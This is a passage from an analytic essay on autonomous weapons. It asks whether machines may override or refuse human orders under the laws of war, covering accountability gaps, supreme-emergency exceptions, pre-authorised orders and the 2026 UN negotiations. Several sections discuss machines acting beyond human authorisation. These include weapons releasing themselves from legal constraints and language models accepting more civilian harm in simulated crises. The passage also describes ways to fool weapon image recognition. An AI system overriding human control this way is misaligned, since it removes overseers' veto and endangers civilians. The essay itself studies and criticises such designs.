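Time pressure weakens the case in a different way. If the launchers are loaded and the crews are raising them to fire, the key-holders may have eight seconds to decide. The log shows that the warning was on the screen for three of those seconds, which proves that the operator had a chance to read it. But Article 30 requires actual awareness, and he might have ticked the box by reflex. The people who designed a procedure that nobody could follow in the time available may deserve more of the blame, although their poor planning would rarely amount to a war crime. Haste is also a better excuse if leaving the block in place would have led to deaths than if it would only have let the column escape.

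The two-key rule can make a conviction harder. Suppose the operator can see patients at the hospital windows but believes the launchers are loaded. His superior knows the launchers are empty but has not seen the patients, because the warning appeared only on the operator's screen. Each assumes the other has checked the rest. Together they know that the strike will kill many people for little military gain, but neither knows this alone, and a criminal court cannot combine their knowledge to find that either had a guilty mind.

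The software could partly avoid this problem by showing both soldiers the same warning and prompting each to record separately the expected harm and advantage. If they still relied on each other, the state might be responsible even if no individual was. Boulanin and colleagues apply the test of what "one or more state agents" could reasonably have foreseen, which allows the two soldiers' knowledge to be considered together.

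### Reaching a courtroom

The International Criminal Court can normally try a war crime only if it happened on the territory of a member state or the accused is a citizen of one. It must also leave the case to national courts unless they are unwilling or unable to deal with it genuinely. The encyclopaedia article *Rome Statute* lists 125 members as of March 2026, not including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. Ukraine is a member, so the court could try a Russian for an unlawful drone strike on Zaporizhzhia. When Ukraine joined, it declared that for seven years it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its own citizens.

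Article 27 of the Rome Statute removes a head of government's immunity before the International Criminal Court, but not before the courts of other countries. The International Court of Justice held in 2002 that a serving foreign minister is immune from prosecution in those courts, even for war crimes. The International Criminal Court has no police and relies on member states to make arrests. It issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children, but Mongolia, a member state, did not arrest him when he visited the following year.

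The state that fired the weapon will usually also hold the log, and the Rome Statute lets states resist disclosing information that would harm their national security. Even with the log, investigators may be unable to explain why the software gave its advice. Miller therefore thinks people must be able to review the basis for such a weapon's decisions. Sealed records might still help a prosecution, because a later government might release them and Article 29 sets no time limit for crimes within the court's jurisdiction.

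Convictions for unlawful attacks in combat are rare and hard to secure. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina in 2011, relying heavily on shells that had landed more than 200 metres from a lawful target. The appeals judges found no sound basis for that distance and acquitted him in 2012 by three votes to two. Judges could object to a fixed distance in a weapon's software for the same reason. The International Criminal Court's first conviction for command responsibility, of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2016, was also overturned on appeal by three votes to two. The majority thought the trial judges had not properly considered how little he could do about troops in another country.

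National investigations often end without a trial. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a building several hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized. Shortly before firing, they sent the target's coordinates to their headquarters, where staff had a list of protected sites but did not notice that the hospital was on it. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because it concluded that a war crime requires intent and that nobody had known the building was a hospital. Software that compared the coordinates with the list could have blocked the attack, and anyone who read its warning and overrode it would have found it hard to claim that they did not know.

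## Whether a machine may set the laws of war aside

In 2001, Perri 6 imagined military machines that would set aside their rules of engagement in "certain types of emergencies". The software would detect the emergency and release the weapon without anyone entering a code.

Perri 6 noted that it would be hard to decide whom to blame for a war crime by an autonomous weapon, since a programmer, a designer, a soldier, a commander and a politician might each have played a part. For that reason, Arkin and colleagues would not let the machine set its legal constraints aside. They would leave that decision to a human, who could openly accept responsibility for it, as nobody would have done if the machine had decided. They think this would help settle who is to blame, though they call it naive to expect it to do so in every case.

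Perri 6 had rules of engagement in mind, and software can sometimes set one aside lawfully. For example, a munition might lose its radio link while circling over rocket launchers beside an evacuated hospital. Its headquarters forbids strikes near hospitals but has approved an exception for launchers that are about to fire on a town. When the crews raise the launchers, the software lifts the ban and the munition attacks. The attack is within headquarters' orders and may well be lawful. Software could also apply a legal waiver, for example by checking that an enemy observer is still using a church tower. The harder case is a machine that fires even though the hospital is full of patients and the attack is unlawful.

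### Who could answer for the attack

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that an army fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes. He rejects three candidates. The programmer did not choose the attack and may have warned that the machine would sometimes choose badly. The commander sent the machine into battle but, if it is truly autonomous, did not control what it did there. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical. He grants that robots may one day distinguish war crimes from legitimate attacks, but thinks the problem of responsibility would remain.

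Andreas Matthias had already named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He thought it unjust to hold people responsible for what a machine does if they lack sufficient control over it. The operator of a machine that keeps learning can no longer predict its behaviour, even in principle. He made a concession for machines that store their facts and rules as symbols, because people can inspect and correct these.

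The best objection is that people can be responsible for taking a risk. Arkin and colleagues point out that hardly anyone thinks it unethical to use cruise missiles or the Phalanx, a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship. A commander who launches a weapon he cannot fully predict chooses to risk other people's lives, and we can blame him for that. But we would be blaming him for recklessness, which is less serious than committing a massacre. If the weapon had behaved lawfully in thousands of realistic tests, he might not even have been reckless.

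Arkin and colleagues also rely on Matthias's concession. Their robot's constraints are readable formulas, and the robot cannot learn during a mission. People can therefore inspect everything it treats as true, and responsibility returns to those who designed, deployed and commanded it. This is less reassuring for a modern weapon, which recognises its targets by machine learning. An engineer could write a readable rule that lifts the hospital constraint when a nuclear launch is imminent. But a trained network would determine whether a launch is imminent, and nobody can read that network in the same way, so an operator could fully understand the rule without knowing when the weapon would apply it.

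Heller, a special adviser on war crimes to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, gives a more radical reply in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He says that machines do not really decide anything, because they carry out targeting rules that people gave them. When an autonomous weapon kills, whoever determined which people and objects it would attack made the decision to kill. He thinks critics have greatly exaggerated the gaps in accountability.

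If Heller is right, only people set the law aside, either by writing an exception into a machine's software or by building a system that might produce exceptions of its own. This is convincing when a person wrote the exception, but less so when the system makes one that its makers neither wrote nor foresaw. Heller quotes the view that even then the machine is an instrument of its developers' will. But a car is also an instrument of its driver's will, and we don't blame the driver for a crash if the brakes failed without warning.

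According to Arkin and colleagues, the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro defines a moral agent as one that adheres to a system of ethics and uses it to choose its actions. Their ethical governor arguably meets this modest definition, but that shows only that a machine can follow rules. Being responsible for breaking one requires more, such as understanding the wrong and being able to accept a penalty for it.

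Christof Heyns, a former United Nations expert on unlawful executions, wrote that a machine "without morality or mortality" cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to use force. Heller objects that this treats the machine as if it decided the way a person does. Neither view gives a machine authority over the laws of war, because the machine either lacks the judgment the decision needs, as Heyns argues, or makes no decision at all, as Heller's objection implies.

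### Guilt

Walzer allows a leader to break the laws of war only if he accepts "the burden of guilt that his action entails". A machine has no conscience and cannot accept punishment, so it cannot meet this condition. This argument assumes that guilt is part of what makes the breach tolerable. If guilt only served to restrain leaders, engineers could replace it with a stricter threshold in the software, which might work better.

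A better objection is that a person can bear the guilt for what he told the machine to do. A minister who signs an exception to the ban on attacking civilians has dirty hands if the weapon later uses it. His position is strange, though, because he is agreeing to a crime that may never happen, against people he cannot yet identify. The weapon might fire years later, after he has left office or died. He would also never face the choice Walzer describes, in which a leader knows who will die and has found no other way. The argument from guilt therefore doesn't rule out a machine carrying out the attack, but it does mean the minister cannot use the machine as an excuse.

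Engineers might one day build a machine that feels remorse. Such a machine would presumably have a claim not to be sent into battle, so armies would lose one of their main reasons for using machines.

### Emergencies that nobody can list

To let a machine break the law in an emergency, engineers have to define an emergency for it. They could list conditions or train the software on examples. Walzer's conditions are hard to list because one is that there is no other way to survive, which depends on diplomacy, allies and weapons that no sensor can detect. Examples are also scarce. Walzer's main example is Britain in 1940–42, and he and Rawls disagree about when that emergency ended.

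On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably caused the satellites' error. A programmer could now add a rule about small numbers of missiles, but in 1983 Petrov thought of it himself while the alarm was sounding.

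Current language models need no list, because they can read reports and apply a vague standard such as "imminent catastrophe" much as a person would. That makes this argument weaker than it was when Arkin and his colleagues wrote. But an army would still have to check whether a model applied the standard correctly, and it has almost no agreed cases to test the model on. In Drinkall's simulated crises, language models accepted more and more harm to civilians as the crisis went on, which makes them poorly suited to this decision.

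False alarms are also a serious problem because supreme emergencies are rare. Suppose a force flies 1,000 munitions a day and the software wrongly detects a supreme emergency on one flight in 100,000. Even this error rate, excellent for a machine, would produce three or four false releases a year, or about 365 in a century, while a country might face one real supreme emergency or none in that century.

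A faulty rule also affects every weapon that carries it. If 1,000 soldiers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that the law no longer applies, the number of unlawful attacks will probably be close to ten. If 1,000 weapons share software with a 1 per cent chance of containing that mistake, the expected number is also ten, but there is a 99 per cent chance of none and a 1 per cent chance of a thousand, perhaps all in the same hour.

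Soldiers are not independent either, since they share orders, training and hatreds, and whole units have committed massacres together. Engineers can also correct a software fault in every weapon once they have found it, which nobody can do with soldiers. These points may well favour machines for ordinary targeting, where mistakes show up early and kill few people. But an exception for supreme emergencies would hardly ever operate, so its faults could stay hidden until it released the whole fleet from the laws of war.

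An enemy could also fake the emergency. If they knew that a weapon would ignore its constraints once it detected a nuclear launch, they could stage the signs of a launch beside a hospital and film the result. Keeping the condition secret would help only until they captured a weapon and read its code, as Ukrainian investigators did with the Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia.

People fall for staged emergencies too, and sometimes leaders stage them for their own public. In August 1939 the SS faked a Polish attack on a German radio station at Gleiwitz to give Hitler a pretext for war. But a deceived commander can become suspicious, ask for another source or wait an hour. The software can make only the checks its designers gave it, and an enemy who has read the code knows them.

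### Speed, lost contact and panic

Speed is the most familiar argument for giving machines more authority. A ship's crew may have seconds to shoot down a missile, and software can find and hit it faster. That is a good reason to let software fire at lawful targets but a poor reason to let it attack unlawful ones, because a leader considering a campaign against civilians has time to make the decision personally. When seconds do count, as with a nuclear missile about to launch, a strike on it will usually be lawful anyway.

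A stronger argument for letting a machine break the law is that it may lose contact with its operators, but lost contact is a reason to withhold that authority. Jamming is common in modern war, and a weapon that is cut off cannot refer decisions to its operators. It would be useful for such a weapon to recognise that a hospital had been evacuated, or that a legal waiver applied to a church. But it has very little information about the wider war, and cannot find out, for example, that the two sides agreed a ceasefire at noon. The Japanese lieutenant Hiroo Onoda held out on a Philippine island until 1974, and killed islanders there, because he believed the Second World War was still going on and dismissed the leaflets announcing Japan's surrender as a trick. A machine with authority to break the law when out of contact could likewise go on attacking after the fighting had ended.

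Heller makes the best argument based on human weakness. He says critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his anger. Decades of psychological research show that real people in danger do none of this reliably. Bias, exhaustion, fear and prejudice distort their decisions. Compassion sometimes leads soldiers to spare people, but Heller thinks anger and stress do more harm than compassion does good. He expects machines eventually to obey the laws of war better than soldiers ever have.

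Arkin and colleagues add that a robot never has to kill in self-defence. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a family's car because he thinks it carries a bomb. A robot could wait, since losing a machine is better than killing a family. Its designers should program it to put civilians' lives above its own survival.

The claim that machines will do better is a prediction, and small models that might fit inside a weapon still did badly in the WARBENCH tests. Even if Heller is right, his argument supports machines that follow the law more strictly than people do. He would replace "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons with "meaningful human certification". A weapon with a built-in permission to break the laws of war should presumably fail any certification based on compliance with them.

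An argument for letting machines break the law would need three other premises: that breaking it is sometimes right, as Walzer believes; that a machine could recognise those occasions more reliably than any leader; and that only the outcome matters. Reserving the decision for humans would then lead to more deaths. The second premise is the weakest in practice, because there are too few cases for anyone to check the machine's record. The third is philosophical, and people who think that a community must make such decisions for itself will reject it.

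### Authority to act for a people

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh argues for delegating much more to machines. In a 2016 article he wrote that robots could become "perfect administrators and enforcers of law, unbiased and tireless engines of legal purpose". He compares sending out a robot that knows the law with sending out a soldier or a police officer. In each case, he argues, we appoint an agent we do not then directly control, and law and morality already have ways of dealing with that.

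*The Automation of Authority* (Phillips, 2021) tests this view on the decision to start a war. Phillips imagines a system, already deployed in peacetime, that watches armed groups around the world. It finds that one group is about to attack and that diplomacy cannot prevent the attack. The system strikes at once, spares civilians as far as possible and takes prisoners. It may notify its own government, but the government has no time to respond. Nothing has gone wrong, yet Phillips asks who has gone to war. According to traditional just war theory, only a legitimate authority may start a war, usually a state that represents its citizens, and in his example the state did not know what was happening.

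Defenders of the machine can reply that the state authorised it in advance, just as a state answers for other agents who act in its name. More boldly, they can drop the requirement of authority and argue that it may not matter who or what begins a war that is just in every other way. Phillips finds this somewhat appealing, and doubts that a competent machine free of human influence would have started the Iraq War.

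Phillips draws on Yitzhak Benbaji, who thinks the requirement of authority protects people by letting them veto a war. Both the society in whose name a state fights and the people the war is supposed to benefit must be able to refuse it. Kuwaitis, for example, could have objected to the American campaign of 1991 to free them, and their objection would have been good evidence that the campaign was unjust. Phillips concludes that a machine that has already attacked cannot satisfy the requirement as it stands, because nobody can veto it, but he leaves open whether the requirement should change.

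His argument concerns starting a war, but it applies at least as strongly to breaking the rules within one. A leader who claims a supreme emergency says that his people's survival requires a crime. His people might prefer to surrender, as some communities have, but they cannot say so if software commits the crime before they hear of the emergency. The British public had no veto in 1942 either, because the government wrongly hid what it was doing, but a critic in Parliament could at least try to expose the raids while they went on.

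MacIntosh's argument also does not extend to permitting unlawful attacks. He argues that robots deserve authority because they enforce the law without bias, but a robot that kills patients to save a country is no longer enforcing it. Elsewhere, according to Phillips, he says that fighting a war successfully includes not provoking others to join the enemy, so an army should fight by rules that people won't find outrageous. In the 2016 article, he thought machines without feelings might be fit to rule us but not to vote with us, since they do not care how things turn out. Choosing between a nation's survival and the lives of foreign civilians seems closer to voting than to enforcing a rule.

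### An order given in advance

Pre-authorisation avoids several of these objections, because a person with political authority decides before the emergency and the machine only carries it out. Suppose a prime minister orders that the constraint protecting residential districts in enemy cities may be lifted for the country's munitions if enemy tanks enter the capital. Engineers encode the order. Six months later the software detects tanks in the capital, and the munitions strike apartment blocks across the border.

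The defence researcher Kate Devitt offers a model for orders of this kind in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023). She proposes "advance control directives", based on the advance care directives that patients write in case they later become unable to make decisions. Commanders would work out beforehand what an autonomous weapon may do when events move too fast, or too slowly, for a person to supervise it properly. Devitt intends the directives to secure moral and legal responsibility for such weapons, and does not propose using them to break the law.

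By her reasoning, the prime minister in the example overrode the law. He chose which rule to suspend and under what condition, and the software only detected that the condition was met. Under the Rome Statute, a conditional order to attack civilians is still criminal once someone carries out or attempts the attack. The engineers and commanders who knowingly put the order into effect share the responsibility. Arkin and colleagues similarly place great responsibility on whoever writes a weapon's rules of engagement and whoever translates them into code.

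Responsibility is less clear if the software was wrong, for example because the tanks belonged to an ally coming to defend the capital. The prime minister never ordered an attack in that situation, and the engineers may have tested the software carefully. We can blame him for staking civilians' lives on a machine's ability to recognise tanks, but only to the limited extent that we can blame a commander for using any unpredictable weapon. Pre-authorisation therefore closes the responsibility gap if the stated condition really arises, but leaves part of it open if the machine detects that condition wrongly.

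The medical comparison also fails on an important point, because a patient who refuses treatment in advance gives up something of his own, while the prime minister gives away the lives of people in another country. A doctor also reads the patient's directive, and if the patient's condition is not quite the one he described, the doctor can ask what he would have wanted.

Britain's nuclear plans include a person who can interpret orders written in advance. Each new prime minister writes letters telling the commanders of the country's missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A commander who opens the letter can still consider whether the situation is the one the prime minister had in mind, whereas an order encoded in a machine would take effect without anyone making that judgment.

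Even a perfectly encoded order can become unjustified before a machine carries it out, because another way to survive may appear. The prime minister could reduce this problem by renewing the order weekly, but reviewing it more often would also reduce his need for a machine to act in his place.

Nuclear deterrence provides the best argument for such an order. Phillips mentions machines that determine when to retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack. An enemy might hope to kill a country's leaders before they could respond, or expect them to be unwilling to kill millions once it was too late to save their own people. An automatic system would retaliate in either case, which may deter the attack. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on a launch order if its leaders were dead, though by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to approve the launch.

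The threat to destroy the enemy's cities is useful only until the first missiles land. After that, carrying it out no longer averts the catastrophe, so Walzer's reason for breaking the law no longer applies by the time the machine acts. One could defend a government for making the threat and still think it wrong to carry it out. A person could decide at that point not to retaliate, but a machine built to make the threat credible has to carry it out.

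Pre-authorisation is much easier to defend when the leader could lawfully order the attack himself on the same facts. For example, a battalion commander who lets a munition strike a church tower only while an enemy observer is using it has delegated a lawful decision.

### What states have agreed

States have agreed on who is accountable but not on what a machine may decide. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles for autonomous weapons. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross, said in Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026) that the commander remains accountable and that "you cannot hold a machine accountable". Under this principle a prime minister cannot blame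 his software, but the principle does not settle whether he may program it with an exception to the laws of war.

The convention's expert group (the GGE on LAWS) spent three years drafting elements for a possible agreement. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) repeated that accountability cannot pass to machines. In March 2026 its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that Russia and the United States, among others, consider existing law sufficient. Others, he said, want new rules because they fear gaps in the laws of war, which place duties on states and individuals, not on machines.

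The group adopted its final report by consensus overnight on 4–5 September 2026. The report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts systems that cannot comply, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, which lost its references to ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The ICRC (2026) had argued in August that the last four requirements helped put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. They would also matter for encoded exceptions, because investigators who cannot trace a weapon's decisions may never learn which condition triggered the exception.

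The report does not appear to contain an exception for emergencies or a procedure for overriding a constraint. In den Bosch mentioned neither when he summarised the agreed elements a week later, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He listed a description of the weapons, the application of the laws of war, the requirement of human control and judgment, measures to reduce risk, and measures on responsibility. Human Rights Watch does not mention an exception or override either. A summary can leave out a clause, but permission to break the law would be inconsistent with a text that requires human judgment to ensure compliance with it.

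Shortly before the group adopted the report, Turkey stated its understanding of paragraph 36(d) for the record, according to another United Nations transcript. It said the paragraph does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human authorised earlier, and that human judgment does not mean constant direct control. No other delegation took the floor to respond. This is one state's reading, and it concerns weapons that act within the law.

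At the same session, In den Bosch explained how specific an earlier human choice has to be, distinguishing between personnel identifying a group of targets themselves, such as a particular formation, and giving the weapon a category to choose from. A weapon that picks its own targets from a category still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. An order to attack "any rocket launcher" would therefore leave the weapon within the text's scope, however carefully a commander had approved the order.

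The review conference in November had to decide what to do with these elements. The United States proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines, according to Alabama Public Radio. Most states wanted more, and in October 163 had supported a United Nations resolution calling for negotiations, as Anews reported. By about two in the morning on the last night, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how this mandate was weakened. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, the draft asked states to "elaborate" an instrument and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

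Work on the instrument is due to run until 2028, and whether it will be legally binding is still undecided. Løvold, who favours a treaty, thinks states that are serious about one will have to pursue it elsewhere. The new instrument could still fill the gap left by the 2019 principle by requiring that any exception programmed into a weapon match one already in the laws of war. But the convention works by consensus, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains, so any of its 128 parties could block such a clause.

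## Whether a machine may refuse a human order

Most objections to a machine that overrides the laws of war do not apply to one that refuses to fire. If a munition refuses to attack rocket launchers parked beside a full hospital, it kills nobody, so there is no unlawful killing to answer for. The refusal also breaks no rule on attack. If it is a mistake, it often only delays the attack, whereas nobody can undo a strike on the hospital.

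These differences are a good reason to let machines refuse attacks without letting them authorise unlawful ones, but only when a refusal does little harm. If the launchers are about to fire on a town, a mistaken refusal may lead to more deaths than a mistaken attack. If a ship's defensive gun misidentifies an incoming missile as an airliner and holds its fire, the crew may die. Some forces also have duties to protect people. An occupying army must maintain public order and safety, and peacekeepers may have orders to defend civilians by force.

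Software that can refuse orders can also end up selecting targets. If a commander proposes ten targets and the software blocks nine, it has in effect selected the tenth. This matters little if the software can refuse only on a few grounds that the commander knew beforehand, but much more if it may evaluate each order on its merits.

### Arkin's refusing robot

Arkin and colleagues ask whether a lethal robot has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order, and answer with "an unequivocal yes". They reason from the rule that members of the armed forces have to obey only lawful orders, and they would require the robot to explain its refusals.

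The comparison with soldiers is loose, because a soldier who refuses has understood the order and risks punishment, and the robot does neither. A right normally protects whoever holds it, but Arkin and colleagues do not suggest that people would wrong the robot by making it fire. Their claim makes more sense as a demand that designers build a weapon that does not carry out forbidden attacks.

Even this demand is weaker than it sounds, because their design lets two people override the robot's refusal. Suppose a captain orders a private to shoot prisoners, and a major confirms the order. The private must still refuse, since no number of officers can make the order lawful, but the robot would fire once it received the second code. Requiring a second person's approval doesn't amount to dissent. If the robot has a responsibility to refuse, designers should leave out the override to fire.

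Designers could choose a refusal that is final, one that people can override, or a warning only.

| Design | When the software objects | If nobody responds | Who can let the attack go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final refusal | The weapon holds its fire | No attack | Nobody during the mission |
| Refusal that people can override | The weapon holds its fire | No attack | Two authorised people |
| Warning only | The operator sees a message | The attack goes ahead | The operator, by doing nothing |

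In the earlier illustration of false alarms, the software flags 18 of 20 unlawful attacks and 98 of 980 lawful ones. If its refusals are final, it stops all 116. Let H be the average harm of an unlawful attack and C the average harm of stopping a lawful one. Final refusals then do more good than harm only if 18H is greater than 98C, so H must be more than about 5.4 times C. That may often be true, because many missed targets are worth little or come within reach again. If the software flagged only 1 per cent of lawful attacks, H would need to be a little more than half of C.

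Suppose that two key-holders review each refusal, and that they lift 80 per cent of the mistaken ones and 10 per cent of the correct ones. The system then stops about 16 unlawful attacks and 20 lawful ones. That is nearly as many unlawful attacks as it would stop without review, but only a fifth as many lawful ones. If the key-holders approve every request to lift a refusal, the system stops no attacks. A warning alone gives less protection than a refusal, because the attack goes ahead if the operator is distracted.

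These averages don't distinguish mistakes from deliberate crimes. An override makes sense for key-holders who want to obey the law, because they can use it to correct the software's errors. But key-holders who want to commit a massacre will lift the refusals that matter most, and only a refusal they cannot override would stop them.

### The soldier's duty to disobey

A customary rule of the laws of war requires every combatant to disobey a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one that an ordinary person would immediately recognise as criminal. Because soldiers are not lawyers, the rule does not require them to analyse every order. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, compare how states explain this duty to their forces. American and British soldiers have to distinguish lawful orders from unlawful ones. Canada describes a manifestly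 unlawful order as one that would shock the conscience of any reasonable person. German soldiers should also refuse an order that violates human dignity or serves no military purpose.

American and German courts responded differently to officers who refused orders over the Iraq War. In 2006 an American lieutenant, Ehren Watada, refused to deploy because he believed the war was illegal. The court would not consider that argument, and he left the army with an "other than honorable" discharge. A German major refused to work on a software project that might support the same war. In 2005 Germany's Federal Administrative Court acquitted him, relying on his constitutional right to freedom of conscience.

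Disobedience is therefore risky. A British soldier who disobeys a lawful command can go to prison for up to ten years. States negotiating the First Additional Protocol considered a clause against punishing anyone who refused an order to commit a grave breach of the Geneva Conventions, but it did not get the necessary two-thirds majority.

The duty to refuse illegal orders became a political issue in the United States in November 2025. American forces had been destroying boats that the government said were carrying drugs, and many lawyers considered the strikes illegal. Six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the military or the intelligence agencies, published a video telling service members that they could and must refuse illegal orders. Trump called this seditious behaviour, punishable by death. The Pentagon began an investigation of one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired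 naval officer. The video restated existing law, but critics objected that the six had named no illegal order and had encouraged troops to doubt their commanders. The dispute was mainly about who may decide when the duty applies.

Later that month The Washington Post reported that American forces had hit one boat a second time on 2 September, killing two survivors of the first strike. The White House defended the second strike as lawful. The Pentagon's law of war manual gives an order to fire on shipwrecked people as an example of a clearly illegal order. A weapon with a constraint against attacking survivors in the water might have refused to fire. But if officials maintained that the wreck was still a lawful target, an engineer would have had to decide whether the constraint covered people clinging to it, and the legal dispute would have taken place months earlier, with fewer people able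 to see it.

The soldier's duty to refuse is also a poor guide to what a machine should refuse, because different things are obvious to people and to software. A private can see that a wounded man has stopped fighting when a camera and a classifier may miss it. But the private may have no way to know that the coordinates he is given belong to a hospital, which software can find instantly. An army should base a machine's grounds for refusal on what the machine can reliably recognise.

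### What is lost when soldiers are replaced

Grimal and Pollard think machines could be better than people at refusing orders. Soldiers hesitate to disobey because they fear a court martial, feel loyal to their comrades and risk looking like cowards, and software has none of these pressures. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, by Arkin, cites a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on troops in Iraq, in which 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian. Reporting a comrade is different from refusing an order, but these answers suggest that few soldiers would readily go against their unit.

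An army might commit fewer ordinary war crimes if its weapons refused some attacks automatically, but it would lose human refusals that no designer foresaw. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers murdered hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. Some of the soldiers refused to take part, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of villagers to protect them. If robots had been sent instead, a constraint against shooting civilians might have made them all hold their fire, which would have saved far more people than Thompson could. But that constraint would not make a robot intervene against its own side, as Thompson did.

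Watada and the German major objected to a whole war rather than a particular target. Like Matthias's ruler who wants a crowd fired on, a government that fights with machines has fewer people to persuade, and it can replace a dozen engineers and key-holders more easily than an army.

### The "minimally just" weapon

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a simpler kind of refusal. People would still choose targets, and the weapon would have only enough AI to abandon a strike if it unexpectedly detected something protected, such as a red cross, a listed religious site or a person surrendering. They call this "minimally just" and contrast it with Arkin's ethical governor, which they call "maximally just" because it is meant to determine everything that is permissible, including whether civilian harm is proportionate. They think this more complicated reasoning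 would allow more fatal errors.

The simpler weapon has an advantage because its AI can cancel an attack but never start one. If it detects a red cross that isn't there, it wastes a missile. If it misses a real one, the result is no worse than with an ordinary missile, unless relying on it has made planners careless. It could also improve weapons armies already use. Galliott and Scholz mention a missile fired at a Red Cross facility and a guided bomb that hits a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses. Recognising emblems would help in the first case but not the second, since trains carry no protective emblem.

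An enemy could paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz reply that this would be perfidy under Article 37 of the First Additional Protocol. Strictly, perfidy means abusing protected status to kill, injure or capture an enemy, but Article 38 forbids any improper use of the emblem. Galliott and Scholz admit that many fighters ignore the law, so they also suggest checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross and watching from the air for new markings.

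Their best reply is that the weapon would react only to a marking that planners did not expect. If planners have already established that the cross on the ammunition store is false, they can record this in the target data, and the weapon will strike. But such an entry is itself an override. Someone could enter a real hospital's red cross as expected, and the weapon would attack the hospital. Galliott and Scholz provide for a log of the weapon's response, but they do not describe a second key for declaring a marking expected. Their design therefore guards against mistakes and late changes better than against a planned crime.

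The enemy could also exploit the delay. The crew of a mobile launcher might unroll a sheet with a red cross when they hear a drone, then drive away before planners can update the target data. If this happened often, commanders would distrust every red cross or switch the feature off, and real hospitals would be in greater danger.

An enemy might also fool a weapon's image recognition. In one experiment, researchers put marks resembling wear and tear on stop signs, and a neural network classified every one as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. An enemy might hide a hospital's red cross from a weapon in the same way, or paint one that the weapon can see and people cannot. Galliott and Scholz point out that a second team, using software that first locates a sign in the whole scene, recognised the altered signs every time. Other experiments have fooled that kind of software too. Galliott and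 Scholz propose publishing the code and training images so that anyone could test them. This would also reveal weaknesses to enemies, but developers could correct them before a war.

### The freedom to spare a lawful target

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue in *Programmed to Obey* that a weapon that refused every unlawful attack would still lack something important. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons can obey the laws of war at least as well as people do. Their objection begins with the fact that these laws permit attacks on lawful targets but never require them, so a soldier who has an enemy in his sights may always decide not to shoot.

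They take their main example from Walzer, who quotes George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Shooting him would have been lawful, and Orwell had come to shoot fascists, but he did not fire because the man was "visibly a fellow-creature".

Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid the dispute over whether machines' lack of compassion matters more than their lack of anger, and base their argument on the freedom to choose. A soldier can spare someone out of pity or on a whim, and either way he shows that the outcome was not fixed. They consider this freedom part of human dignity because the soldier remains the author of his actions, not just a part in a machine, and the person in his sights can still hope to live. If an autonomous weapon attacks without human control, both lose this part of their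 dignity.

The freedom also limits the scale of war. A weapon that applies the law perfectly might always use all the force the law allows against every lawful target it can find. Shany and Shereshevsky conclude that a person must be able to intervene in the targeting decision during the attack. Any state that wants to remove this ability should have to show that its weapon would improve compliance with the law enough to make up for the loss.

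Shany and Shereshevsky find some legal support for this requirement in the principle of humanity, and more in human rights law. The United Nations Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was a member, interprets the right to life as including a life with dignity. The laws of war usually take priority in combat, but Shany and Shereshevsky argue that human rights law can govern a question the laws of war don't address. They accept that states may not agree, and would prefer a new rule written for autonomous weapons.

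Their legal premise is sound, and some evidence supports the worry about scale. Arkin cites a study of 400 American soldiers in the Second World War, which found that only 15 per cent had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 per cent had the opportunity. Historians have questioned how its author, S. L. A. Marshall, arrived at his figures, and many of the men may have held their fire out of fear rather than mercy. But if even half of the soldiers in a battle don't shoot, machines that always do could kill many more people under the same orders. The 2009 ethical governor would always shoot when its orders obliged it to attack, so the machine would have to carry out attacks that the law permits but doesn't require.

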